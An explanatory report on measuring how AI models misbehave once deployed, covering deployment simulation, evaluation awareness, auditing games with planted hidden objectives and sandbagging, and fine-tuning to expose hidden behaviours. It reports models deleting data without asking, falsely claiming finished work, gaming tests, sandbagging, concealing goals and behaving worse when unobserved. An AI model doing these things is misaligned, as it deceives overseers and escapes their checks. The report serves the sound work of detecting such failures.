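This advantage is smaller for agents. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and a developer can't let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using the original transcript and a copy of the files from that time. In one experiment, a judge shown a real and a simulated transcript picked the simulated one as real 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the simulating model didn't have the original transcript and files, the rate was 11.6 per cent.

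OpenAI used this technique for GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

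Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of test awareness in its own invented scenarios. Astra showed this awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model was so often aware and testing lasted only three days.

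### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these chats through five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

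Forecasts based on the public chats were rough but useful. They were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and about 95 per cent were within a factor of 11. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65. The chats also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in real use, even though they predated that behaviour.

Forecasts of failures that involve tools or long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as forecasts of other failures. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

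Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may show doubts that the answer leaves out, the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the chats to compare 15 models from four companies. They acknowledge that the grader, an OpenAI model, may have been "marking its own homework". An older OpenAI model ranked the 15 almost identically, but it could share the grader's preferences. The ranking also closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, on the 11 models in both. This match is reassuring about the grader, but both methods may mostly measure common, minor failures rather than the severe ones Petri is meant to find.

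An outsider who uses WildChat still has to trust OpenAI's report that the forecasts match its private data. Nobody has published a similar check for another company's models.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the faults are planted, auditors can know how many they missed, which they can't know for real faults.

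Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025. They trained a model to make reward hacking its objective and to keep that objective secret. Three of the four human teams discovered the objective. Anthropic later released an open version of the model and reported that this version withstands red teaming by people who can only talk to it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game. They tended to fixate on their first ideas and did better when many ran in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

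In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models had learned not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behaviour was right.

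Unlike these exercises, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how often auditors wrongly accuse an honest model. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately hiding their abilities on some tests. The other three were honest, but the opposing team had given them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

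| Exercise | Planted faults found | Honest models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
| Anthropic, one AI auditor | In 13% of attempts | Not tested |
| Anthropic, pooled AI auditors | In 42% of attempts | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | In 35.5% of attempts | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | In 58.0% of attempts | Not tested |
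| Taylor and colleagues, first round | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

A buyer might think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault. If an auditor who would find the fault 35.5 per cent of the time finds nothing, that chance falls only to 39 per cent, even if the auditor never raises a false alarm. With the best tool, it falls to 30 per cent. Repeating the audit may not help much, because the same auditor tends to miss the same faults. The auditor found one AuditBench model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 15 of 16 using a better tool.

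Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the fault. The hardest models had been trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession. Auditors succeeded on these models in only 22.2 per cent of attempts on average. No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 160 hours on the first round and classified only one model correctly. In a second round they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Accusing every model of sandbagging would have done as well. Training on a single correct answer always restored a sandbagging model's full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers stress that their sample was too small to estimate detection or false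 alarm rates.

Auditors can separate faulty models from clean ones more easily when they know what to look for. Another of Anthropic's agents wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named. In 88 per cent of runs, the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, but a buyer often has no list of behaviours to test for.

### A limit from an audited sample

A developer that plants faults among its transcripts can use the share that auditors find to correct its estimate of the failure rate.

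Suppose a developer mixes ten harmful conversations into its logs and auditors find eight. The auditors then check 100,000 randomly chosen real conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, the rate of failures they would notice is at most about 3 in 100,000. If they notice 80 per cent of failures, the limit on all failures is 3/(100,000 × 0.8), or 3.75 in 100,000. A hospital with a million similar conversations a year could still have about 38 failures.

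Ten planted faults are too few to show that the auditors notice 80 per cent of faults. Auditors who notice only 49 per cent would still find at least eight of ten about 5 per cent of the time, and at that rate the limit would be about 6 in 100,000. If the auditors found 80 of 100 planted faults, they would probably notice at least 72 per cent of faults overall, and the limit would be about 4.2 in 100,000. Planting more faults takes little work compared with auditing more conversations.

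The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the use the buyer cares about, and that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. The second assumption matters most. If auditors notice 80 per cent of planted failures but only 8 per cent of real ones, the limit rises tenfold, to 37.5 in 100,000. People can plant only failures they have thought of, and auditors have often thought of the same ones. A developer could plant copies of real failures that were discovered through complaints or accidents, but these may also be easier to notice than failures nobody has found.

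Faults planted in models have the same weakness, and may be either easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their training changes only a small part of a model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed naturally. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the opposing team built its models to fool auditors, so accidental sandbagging might be easier to catch.

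AuditBench's detection rates can't go into this formula because they measure how often an auditor identifies a model's general tendency after many conversations, not how often the auditor notices one bad conversation in a log.

### Bringing out hidden behaviour with a little training

Some models behave badly only in situations that an auditor may never think to try, so in ordinary tests they look the same as models without the fault. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues looked for a test that would distinguish the two.

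Researchers tested for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning models on blatant examples of it, while letting the training change only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to need a smaller change to show it everywhere than a model without it. To compare models, they divided the behaviour's score after this limited training by its score after unrestricted training. For example, if a judge gives scores of 32 and 50, the result is 0.64.

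The first experiment used five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers, only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack could not distinguish the two. After training with 5 per cent of the weights, the model with the hidden fault showed it more strongly in all five pairs.

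The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model, which had no planted behaviours, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The researchers picked these seven models partly because the models showed their behaviour clearly, so the other AuditBench models might be harder to separate.

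Kane and colleagues then tested a fault that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights, the score was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

If the share of weights is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. Some behaviours are also harder to teach than others. All five of the small models with hidden faults struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so secretly. An auditor therefore needs models or behaviours for comparison, and has to guess the type of fault in advance.

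Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also can't identify which situation triggers the behaviour. For now, a positive result is a good reason to investigate further but doesn't prove there is a fault, and a negative result doesn't rule one out.

### What can spoil a test

If a model was trained on a test, or on something very like it, a pass may not distinguish real safety from hidden failure. This happened with Anthropic's honeypots in *Teaching Claude Why*. OpenAI built two of its tests for Astra after it had finished training the model, so Astra could not have practised on them directly. Once a developer has used such a test to improve its next model, the buyer needs a new test.

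A developer can also get a flattering result by choosing the sample. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than between one release and the next. A developer that chose its weeks after seeing the counts could therefore make many new models look better than the ones they replaced. A developer should set the dates, account types and rules for excluding conversations before counting.

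Grader errors are harder to detect because the same grader often produces both the forecast and the result. If it misses a certain kind of failure, the forecast and measured rates will both be zero, and the forecast will look perfectly accurate. Deployment simulation can therefore show that a developer predicts its grader's verdicts well, but people still need to check those verdicts against transcripts, including transcripts the grader did not flag.

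Graders may also be better at judging one model than another. OpenAI's graders relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore come from graders missing more of its misbehaviour. This would explain the whole drop from 73 severe flags to 34 only if the grader caught Astra's severe actions at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are easy to recognise without reading the model's reasoning. Missed misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation for a drop in subtle failures, such as deliberately poor work.

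A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its output, so evaluation awareness can make a test's results unreliable even when the measured rate of awareness is low.

### Who can run which test

Private data is the remaining obstacle. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes estimated rates of disallowed content based on conversations resembling real use, but only someone with access to those conversations can check the estimates.

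| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Moving a fixed failure to a new setting | The product as customers use it |
| Replaying public chats | Access to the model and a grader |
| Replaying an organisation's own conversations | Its own records and early access to the new version |
| Auditing a sample of all users' conversations | The developer's logs |
| Searching old logs harder | The developer's logs |
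| Planting faults among transcripts | Control of the transcripts and auditors who don't know which are planted |
| Limited fine-tuning | The model's weights, or a fine-tuning service adapted for audits |

A buyer can't audit the developer's logs, but it can ask the developer to let an independent auditor do so and to plant faults in the logs that the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor could publish the sample size, the share of planted faults it found and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate without revealing anyone's conversations.

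A hospital that already uses a model can also run its own deployment simulation. Before accepting a new version, it could replay 2,000 of last month's conversations, with its usual protections for patients' data, and have clinicians check the new version's replies. If they found none harmful, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, or about 0.19 per cent if they had caught only 80 per cent of the faults planted among the replies. The hospital could then write down its forecast, switch versions and have the clinicians check another 2,000 conversations a month later. These conversations would include the attached files and business accounts that OpenAI left out.
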